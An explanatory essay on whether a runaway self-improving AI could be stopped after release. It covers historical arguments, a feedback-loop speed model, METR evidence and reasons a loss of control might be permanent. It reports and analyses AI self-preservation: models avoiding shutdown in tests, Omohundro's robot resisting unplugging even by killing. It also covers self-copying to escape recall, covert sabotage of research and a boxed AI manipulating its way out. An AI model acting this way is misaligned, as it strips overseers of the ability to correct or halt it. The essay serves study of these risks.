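# Whether a runaway AI process could be stopped after release, and the case for preventing it

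## What is a runaway AI process, and what would count as stopping it?

A runaway AI process is one in which AI systems improve themselves, copy themselves, or do both, and continue without the consent of the people responsible for them. Mathematicians were writing about the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when the most impressive learning programs played checkers. It became a practical matter in the 2020s, as AI companies began handing parts of their own research to their models. The usual fear is that nobody could stop such a process once it had started. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "started" and "stopped" mean, since each can refer to several different events.

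### Models, weights and compute

A present-day AI model is physically a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly companies should release advanced models, explains that the weights determine how a model behaves by setting how much each part of the input counts. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. They start with numbers that do nothing useful, feed in enormous quantities of text and other data, and have a program adjust the numbers repeatedly until the output is close to what they want. Running a model means loading the file onto chips, which then calculate a response to whatever a user or another program sends.

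Training and running an AI model both take computing power, or compute, which people count in chips or arithmetic operations. Training a leading model uses a large data centre for weeks or months, while running a single copy takes a small fraction of that hardware. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, models improve with more compute in training and when developers let them use more of it on intermediate steps before they answer.

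Switching a model off therefore does not destroy it. The file stays on the disk, and anyone who has a copy and enough chips can start it again.

### From self-improvement to loss of control

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some companies count any feedback from an AI model into the making of the next one, while others reserve the term for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Programmers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, so the process has been going on for years under the looser definition. The stricter definition had not been met by June 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a system able to design and develop its own successor and added, "We are not there yet". In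 September, Anthropic said that Claude, its own model, was leading 26% of its model research and development under human supervision. The difference matters for control because people involved in the process can decline to take the next step.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up with each round and quickly carries AI far beyond human ability. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, gave Fortune the usual reason for expecting the speed-up: AI works much faster than people do, so research gets faster as AI does more of it. The result would be superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The singularity, a term writers use in several ways, is the point at which an intelligence explosion drives technological change beyond human prediction and control.

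An AI process can run away without an intelligence explosion. A model that kept copying itself onto other people's computers would qualify, even if its abilities never improved. So would a model that stayed on its developer's computers but kept improving itself after staff told it to stop.

Loss of control is the broader term, for any situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or halt an AI system. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, called the term "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, it includes a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. The study describes a scale from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. Deviations, the lowest level, do harm but don't have national consequences. Bounded loss of control does severe damage and is difficult but possible to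 contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control narrowly, as a situation in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a plan for handling such emergencies, Gruetzemacher (2026) stresses the difference between the two cases. An extremely costly case calls for a response plan, but in an impossible case the only useful work is done beforehand, by closing off the routes by which an AI could get into that position. On this view, whether regaining control is impossible depends partly on how people have built their infrastructure, which they can change.

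### Three senses of release

"After release" can mean after any of three events. One is the start of the process, when a developer sets AI systems to work on their successors and lets the loop run. At that point, the whole process may still be running in the company's data centres, where its staff can reach it.

In another case, copies of the model run on computers that the developer does not control. Someone may have stolen the file, or the model may have copied itself. The developer can still shut down its own machines, but it has no direct way to shut down the others and may not know where they are.

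The third event is publication of the weights, which lets anyone download them. Companies often do this deliberately. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal to tighten access as models become more capable, says that open weights allow private use, reproducible research and independent auditing, and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. It also notes that a company hosting a model on its own computers can monitor usage, revoke access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the company loses all of these abilities over that copy, and the new holder can remove the safety mechanisms or build the model into an agent that acts on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the resulting risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

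The US government relied on such levers in June 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent models. The government could send this order to Anthropic because users reached the models through the company. It would have had nobody to send the order to if the models' weights had already been on thousands of private disks.

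Each of these events changes who can act, and any of them can happen without the others. For example, a published model may be too weak to do much harm, and a self-improving model may never leave its developer's computers.

### Three senses of stopping

Stopping can likewise mean several things. It can mean halting further improvement, so that no more capable version appears. It can mean eradication, meaning that every working copy is removed, whether running or stored, so a single file left on a disconnected drive is enough for the attempt to fail. It can also mean undoing the effects. Money and repair work can sometimes do this, but it is impossible in other cases, such as when people have died or a secret has been revealed.

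Suppose a company discovers that its model has been improving itself overnight without permission, and that last week's version is also running on a few rented machines abroad. The company cuts the power to its data centre. The improvement stops at once, because the rented machines are far too few to train a successor, but the copy abroad keeps running. If that copy has already used stolen passwords to publish a bank's customer records, even wiping every machine involved would not make the records private again. The engineer who cut the power and the bank's customers could reasonably disagree about whether the shutdown worked.

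Containment limits what an AI can reach or affect so that it cannot operate freely, but does not necessarily end it. Gruetzemacher's plan, which follows the standard routine for computer security incidents, starts with containment, followed by what it calls threat neutralisation, and then recovery. If the authorities lift the restrictions before neutralising the AI, it can operate freely again, perhaps from dormant copies on scattered devices. Recovery includes repairing damage done by the response as well as by the AI. For example, a country that shut down its networks to contain an AI must also repair the harm the shutdown caused.

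Therefore, even if nobody could eradicate the copies, somebody might still be able to halt their improvement, and people might be able to live tolerably with a few contained surviving copies.

### Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge

Alan Turing raised the idea of an off switch as early as 1951, in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May. He asked where people would stand if machines came to think more intelligently than they did. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said the species would feel greatly humbled. Turing made this concession while arguing about human pride, and he did not examine whether the switch would work. He thought the danger "remote but not astronomically remote", something for the next millennium. He was blunter in another talk of about the same date, *Intelligent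 Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, where he said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

Nine years later, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a working switch might not help, because stopping a machine takes information as well as the power to stop it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense where their limbs are. People whose machine processes data faster than they can follow may not know "until too late, when to turn it off". One of his examples is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum output. The unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he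 should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener insisted that machines can outrun their operators without surpassing human intelligence. His evidence was a checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. His is the hardest of the early arguments to dismiss because it assumes only that machines act faster than people and that people take time to understand what the machines are doing. He concluded that when a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody has the data to intervene, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He also wrote of servants that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He did not call for a halt to the work, but he did call it naive to assume that faster use of new powers is always better.

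In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

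Good's proviso relies on the machine to tell us how to control it, so we would already need its cooperation, and Good does not explain how to secure that. His deduction also has a gap, because even if a machine can design a better machine, each improvement could be harder than the last. We would need evidence to know whether the loop would accelerate or stall.

Good's essay opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, an attitude that is easy to miss if one knows only the famous passage. Good put the machine's possible value at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world, but admitted that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant.

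Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, complained that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called the event a singularity because it would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected it between 2005 and 2030, but allowed that it might never come, for instance if the brain turned out to have far more computing power than most researchers believed. He thought the singularity would happen if it was possible.

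Vinge then considered the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them with rules or physical barriers and examining their output. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with a thin data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of thought inside takes about half a minute outside. He had little doubt that, over some years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He was also unconvinced by the idea of building the rules into the machine's mind. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than unrestricted versions, and that competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

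Competition was also why he doubted that anyone could avoid the singularity. Even if every government understood and deeply feared the threat, he argued, the economic and military advantages of each advance were so great that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

These arguments rest on analogy and can be challenged. Vinge assumes the factor of a million, and the masters in his story never consider refusing all advice. In his remark about laws, he forecasts how governments would behave. He bases this forecast on competitive pressure, without looking at how real bans on weapons or technologies have fared. He was not quite a fatalist, though, since he wrote that people initiate the process and have some freedom to set the conditions under which it begins.

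### Two questions

Vinge's two doubts correspond to two still-open questions, whether people could stop a runaway AI process after release and whether they should choose prevention or management. Prevention means not creating superintelligence, or not starting the self-improvement that leads to it, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Management means letting development continue with tests, thresholds, pacing, emergency powers and defences.

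Knowing whether a runaway AI process could be stopped does not settle whether it should be prevented. If nobody could stop it, prevention would look much more attractive, but the case for it would still depend on how likely the process is to go wrong, what people would lose by doing without it, and whether a ban would hold. Vinge expected both confinement and laws to fail. If somebody could stop it, doing so might still cause more harm than anyone should agree to risk. The most severe responses in Gruetzemacher's plan involve shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. The plan nonetheless favours hardening infrastructure over pausing AI development, on the ground that governments could be persuaded to do it. Good wanted the machine built early, even though he saw that everything depended on its docility.

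## How fast could AI self-improvement run, and would there be time to react?

Good left open whether the loop of self-improvement would speed up or stall, which determines how long people would have to notice a runaway process and act on it. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems took over improving AI software while the stock of chips stayed the same. They put the question in a form that anyone can check with simple arithmetic.

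### A model of the feedback loop

The model relates AI software to research with the formula S = R^r. S is the level of the software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips. R is all the research that people and machines have put into the software so far, and r measures the return on that research. If r is 2, doubling the total research makes the software four times as good, but if r is 0.5, the total research has to quadruple to make the software twice as good.

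A second assumption is that AI systems do all the research, at a rate proportional to S, so software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month.

Each doubling of S multiplies R by 2^(1/r), so it needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous doubling. The AI researchers are also twice as productive as they were for the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

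Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. For r = 2, the multiplier is about 0.71, so the next doublings take 2.8, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0 months, and the total time approaches about 13.7 months however many doublings follow. For r = 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so the next doublings take 8 and 16 months. The table adds two cases in between, and its last column gives the time for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as good.

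| r | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | about 340 years |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | about 25 months |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | about 13 months |

The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. If r is only just above 1, the loop accelerates fairly slowly, but even an r of exactly 1 produces a thousandfold improvement in a little over three years.

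Suppose a government needs three months to reach a decision and starts when the fourth doubling begins. If r is 2, that is almost nine months in, and the software goes through nearly three more doublings before the government decides, rising from 8 times its original level to about 56 times. If the government had started on the first day, the software would have reached only about 1.6 times its original level by the time of the decision. If r is 0.5, the fourth doubling takes 32 months, so a three-month delay hardly matters.

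In the r = 2 case, half of the 13.7 months has passed by the time the software reaches four times its original level. Much of the time for deliberation would be gone before people saw anything very dramatic.

### What the model leaves out

The formula reaches infinity after 13.7 months, which is impossible for anything real, so it must fail before then. It omits, among other things, the need for compute. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a workforce that is ten times as productive may spend its time waiting for the same chips. A full training run also takes weeks or months, which leaves little room for a one-month doubling unless the improvements don't require a full run.

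Software improvement also has a physical limit, because a given chip performs only so many operations per second and even perfect software could get only so much out of them. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. In *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts one estimate of how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. As software approached the limit, r would fall and the curve would flatten.

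All of these omissions make the model too fast. It also leaves out the chips that companies keep buying, which would speed things up, and it starts on the day when AI does all of the research, although people still do a good part of it. The 4 months for the first doubling is only an illustration. If it took 8 months, all the times in the table would double.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long skilled people took to do them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) used 228 tasks, mostly from software and research engineering. It found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

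In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. That is tenfold growth a year, and if it held, by late 2027 models would be completing tasks of nearly seven working weeks. This growth is no faster than the 89-day doubling time from January. The task sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but on this measure growth since 2024 looks fast and steady, with no clear sign of acceleration.

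The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

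Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a subtler problem. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A single trend line through the whole record combines some easy early growth with harder later growth.

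A larger doubt is whether results on well-defined tasks predict how well AI can do research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

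Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam, a technologist and novelist, takes this as evidence that superintelligence is much further off than the charts suggest. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half. His case therefore depends more on his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. He also answers several objections, including that some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible.

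### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's September figure of 26% for research led by Claude does not measure how much faster the research goes. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the company expects overall progress to rise less than its figures for coding and experiments. It hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

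*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models. This unevenness matters for speed because a research project moves at the pace of whatever part still needs a person.

The best evidence on the speed-up comes from Anthropic, which publicly warned about self-improvement in June. From August to October, it let a small METR team examine internal data and interview about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts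 for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument METR relied on most. Even so, a speed-up of between 1.4 and 2 times is well above what some forecasters had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

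### Is r above one?

One can estimate r by dividing the number of times software has doubled by the number of times cumulative research has doubled over the same period. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on how one measures software and how one counts research done by machines. Chips and trained staff have grown along with research, so it is hard to tell which of the three produced the improvement.

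Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the self-improvement loop into three links that must hold: better models yield more research labour, more labour yields more total research (including experiments), and more research yields better models. He thinks the Anthropic data strengthens the first link a lot, since a moderate improvement in the models seems to have produced much more labour. He thinks it strengthens the third a little, because some of the recent progress came from research getting easier.

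The second link involves compute. Some economists hold that research cannot speed up much unless chips and labour grow together. Davidson replies that the pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled when its labour accelerated, even though its compute growth did not, and that this rules out the stronger versions of the view. Chips could still become a bottleneck at five or ten times the old pace, a version of the view he has always found more plausible. He concludes that whether progress would keep accelerating "could go either way", which means that r in the model may be above or below 1.

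He has since looked more closely at one form of the compute problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026). Some inventions barely help until training runs are large. If companies had to keep enlarging their training runs to benefit from these inventions, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly than past trends suggest. He guesses that the effect is small, based on how he thinks companies measure their own progress. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

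The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less cautious. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's estimate into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, five months ahead of the group's own scenario of a runaway in 2027. If nobody deliberately slows down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Before the METR report, the group's most bullish member gave even odds of reaching that point before 2029. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the veteran AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

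These forecasts rely heavily on one year of data from one company. They may be right, but METR's data is much stronger evidence about when AI will be able to do all the research than about the value of r after that date.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the claim that AI will keep improving at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, first shows how strong that claim is. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. A 1960 projection had the world's population becoming infinite by 2026, but population growth slowed instead. Thorstad thinks that anyone who forecasts such growth needs unusually good evidence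 that it will continue.

Thorstad doesn't find that evidence in the leading defences. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, argued that small differences in design ability produce large differences in the systems designed, citing the contrast between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The same objection applies to the 2026 data, since a speed-up measured over one year does not show that it would last through ten doublings.

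Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration, because r already includes the effect of ideas getting harder to find. In the chip example, transistor counts doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over the period. Because research productivity fell 18-fold, the industry needed about 18 times the research effort to keep that pace, which is a little over four doublings. If cumulative research grew in step with annual effort, r for transistor counts was about 5, far above the threshold for an explosion. There was no explosion because transistors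 did not do the research, so better chips added to the research workforce only indirectly. Returns to drug research appear to be much lower, and we can't infer r for AI software from either case.

His argument from bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This limit rules out infinite growth, but it is less reassuring about reaction time, since research at ten times the old pace fits a year of progress into about five weeks.

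Physical limits also constrain hardware. Transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad is right that any path meets some limit eventually, but software could improve a good deal on existing chips before reaching its own.

He adds that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady, linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He challenged his opponents to produce a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon might qualify, although a sceptic could reply, citing Fithian's result, that measuring in hours of human work exaggerates progress. For people deciding when to act, the unit matters less than when AI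 will be able to do everything a research team does.

Separate evidence suggests that self-improvement loops stall without outside help. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that revise their own answers, instructions or program code. Most level off quickly. One well-known method stops improving after a few rounds, and models often get worse when they correct themselves without outside feedback. Training successive generations of models on machine-written text can also degrade them. The research loop inside a company avoids some of these problems because it runs experiments and scores the results against external tests. But the findings suggest that a model cut off from experiments and fresh data would not improve much by introspection.

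Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not do much to slow research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument is persuasive against a thousandfold improvement within weeks, but much weaker against a fivefold or tenfold one, which could be enough for AI to outpace the people in charge.

### Would an AI build its own replacement?

An AI that could improve itself might have good reason to refuse. The usual case for fearing advanced AI is that a capable system could have almost any goal, that nearly any goal gives it reason to protect itself and gather resources, and that nobody knows how to make sure a system more capable than its maker has the goals its maker intended. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, observes that all of this still holds when the maker is an AI.

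In his example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel, and the new system starts dismantling the hardware on which the old one runs. Copying the original goal into the new system does not necessarily help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips that it makes itself, the first has built a more capable competitor. (Salib notes that his talk of fears and reasons can be read as metaphor; the argument only needs systems that act as if they had them.)

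The outcome then depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the improved version with their own goals. A system that could improve itself but did not see the danger would go ahead, and so would one that had solved alignment. Salib thinks systems will more likely recognise the danger early and solve alignment late, because recognising the danger takes only roughly human intelligence, while people still find alignment hard. He also argues that AIs could cooperate better than people do to avoid an arms race. He predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches about human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

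The argument depends mostly on that last condition. In 2026 people run the self-improvement loop, and models do research on their successors because companies assign it to them. If a model refused openly, its developer might retrain it or give the work to another model. If it sabotaged the work in secret, people would already have lost some control over it. The argument is also weakest for the kind of AI that most developers would like to build, one that does not care about its own survival and would help with its replacement without complaint. And an AI that did solve alignment for itself would build a successor that shared its goals, which might not be ours.

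Salib's point makes it less likely that a misaligned AI would secretly rush to improve itself. But it has little bearing on a company that keeps using its models to develop the next generation, because the company's reasons matter more there than the model's.

### How much time each speed leaves

If a takeoff lasted hours or days, only measures already in place could help, such as automatic limits on a training run or staff authorized to stop it without asking anyone. Bostrom took such speeds seriously. Training and experiments take time, so it is hard to believe that the whole process of reaching superintelligence could be that fast, but a single dangerous step, such as a model copying itself to other machines, could take minutes.

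A takeoff of about a year, as in the r = 2 case, leaves time for a company to halt its own work and for a government to issue an emergency order like the one Anthropic received in June. Officials would need the legal power, the technical advice and preferably a draft order before the later doublings began. An ordinary law would probably come too late, and a treaty negotiated from scratch almost certainly would. By then the AI might already have done things that people couldn't reverse.

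If r is near or a little below 1, or if bottlenecks keep progress to a few times its old pace, people would have years to react. That is enough time for audits, legislation and some international negotiation if work on them starts early, but it would still be tight. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster even without further acceleration, and he doesn't think society could handle that. Policy could proceed at its usual pace only if r were much lower, such as 0.5.

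Factories and laboratories take time to build, which may leave more time to react. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would fit into one calendar year. She suspects that many people who expect powerful AI soon but do not worry much about it think this number will stay low. But this construction delay only helps against dangers that need factories, and an AI would not need them to break into computers or persuade people.

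In every case, some of the time to react passes before outsiders can see what is happening. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and the evidence about how much those models speed up research is mostly confidential. METR's team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic before publishing its estimate. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles in slightly less time than that.

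## Why might a loss of control be permanent?

Reacting late would matter less if people could take control back afterwards. Those who think they couldn't tend to combine five arguments without distinguishing them: copies of an AI are hard to recall, an AI that expects to be switched off has reason to prevent it, people come to depend on the AI, the knowledge of how to build it survives, and a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to try again. The arguments about copying, dependence and knowledge already apply to fairly weak AI, the argument about shutdown applies to somewhat more capable AI, and the argument about trying again applies only to superintelligence.

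Calling a loss of control permanent is a strong claim, because failing to regain control by a certain date shows only that people need more time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain what removed every realistic way to regain control.

### Copies are hard to recall

Eradication becomes much harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose investigators have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding every copy is about 90% if there are 10 copies, 37% if there are 100, and 1 in 23,000 if there are 1,000.

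*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article on states' duty to regulate AI, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that spreads across the internet as an "intelligence virus" with no central switch. People can already copy present-day models by stealing their weights or downloading published ones. As with a computer worm, the difficulty of recall doesn't depend on the AI's intelligence or aims.

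This argument is correct, but it doesn't prove that a loss of control would be permanent, because an AI could exist forever without staying out of control. A stored file does nothing until somebody runs it on enough chips, and an old model may become less dangerous as defenders get better models.

### Why an AI might resist being switched off

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that always chooses the action with the most expected wins will try to stay plugged in. This weakens roboticists' common reassurance that they can always unplug a machine.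 If the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, its best plan may be to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. The robot also has reason to put copies of itself in different places, so that losing one matters less.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the general version, which he called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, because these help with almost anything. The reasoning goes as follows:

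1. An agent has a goal that depends on what happens in the future.
2. It can usually do more for that goal if it is still running and still has the goal.
3. It therefore has reason to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, even if it places no value on survival itself.
4. Computing power, money and greater ability would also help, so it has reason to acquire them.
5. People who might switch it off or take its resources are in the way, so it has reason to act before they do.

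Bostrom combined this with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, we can't count on a very intelligent AI to have humane goals. He also thought that software able to copy itself would have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve any particular machine it runs on. Such an AI might let people switch off one copy if another would keep pursuing the goal.

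Whether an AI would resist being shut down depends on what else it values. Suppose the chess robot will win 1,000 games if it stays on, but faces a 50% chance of being unplugged first, so it expects 500 wins. Resisting would take up time worth 10 games and reduce the risk to 10%, which gives it 890 expected wins, so it resists. Now suppose the robot also values the roboticist's safety, and counts the harm that resisting would do him as equal to losing 500 games. Resisting is then worth only 390 games, so the robot does not resist.

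In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) notes that an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on can help with one while damaging another. The argument for catastrophe also depends on an AI resisting shutdown while its own actions are leading to disaster, even though a disaster would ruin many of the goals it might have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he observes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it.

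He also thinks language models understand people's intentions too well to behave like the machines in the old thought experiments. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said it would not, on moral grounds. This is some evidence that the model understood the problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do.

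Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence, finding some truth in the idea that power is useful to most agents with randomly generated goals. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. A laboratory, for example, is more useful than a newspaper for some goals and less useful for others. The prediction that agents will seek power is more reliable when one option offers absolute or nearly absolute power, so the argument is strongest for superintelligence. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a more sceptical analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who would not give better than even odds that an agent's choices promote its own survival, but did find a bias towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open.

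Some existing models resist shutdown in tests. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and continued to further problems between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in the OpenAI models, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Thorstad replies that the task involved no serious harm, and that resistance disappeared in three models when Google DeepMind researchers explained exactly how to comply. *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation in 15 models, however, concludes that clearer instructions reduce such behaviour at most partly. Models don't need to be superintelligent to resist shutdown in this way,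 but resisting it permanently would take much more than avoiding a shutdown script.

### The treacherous turn

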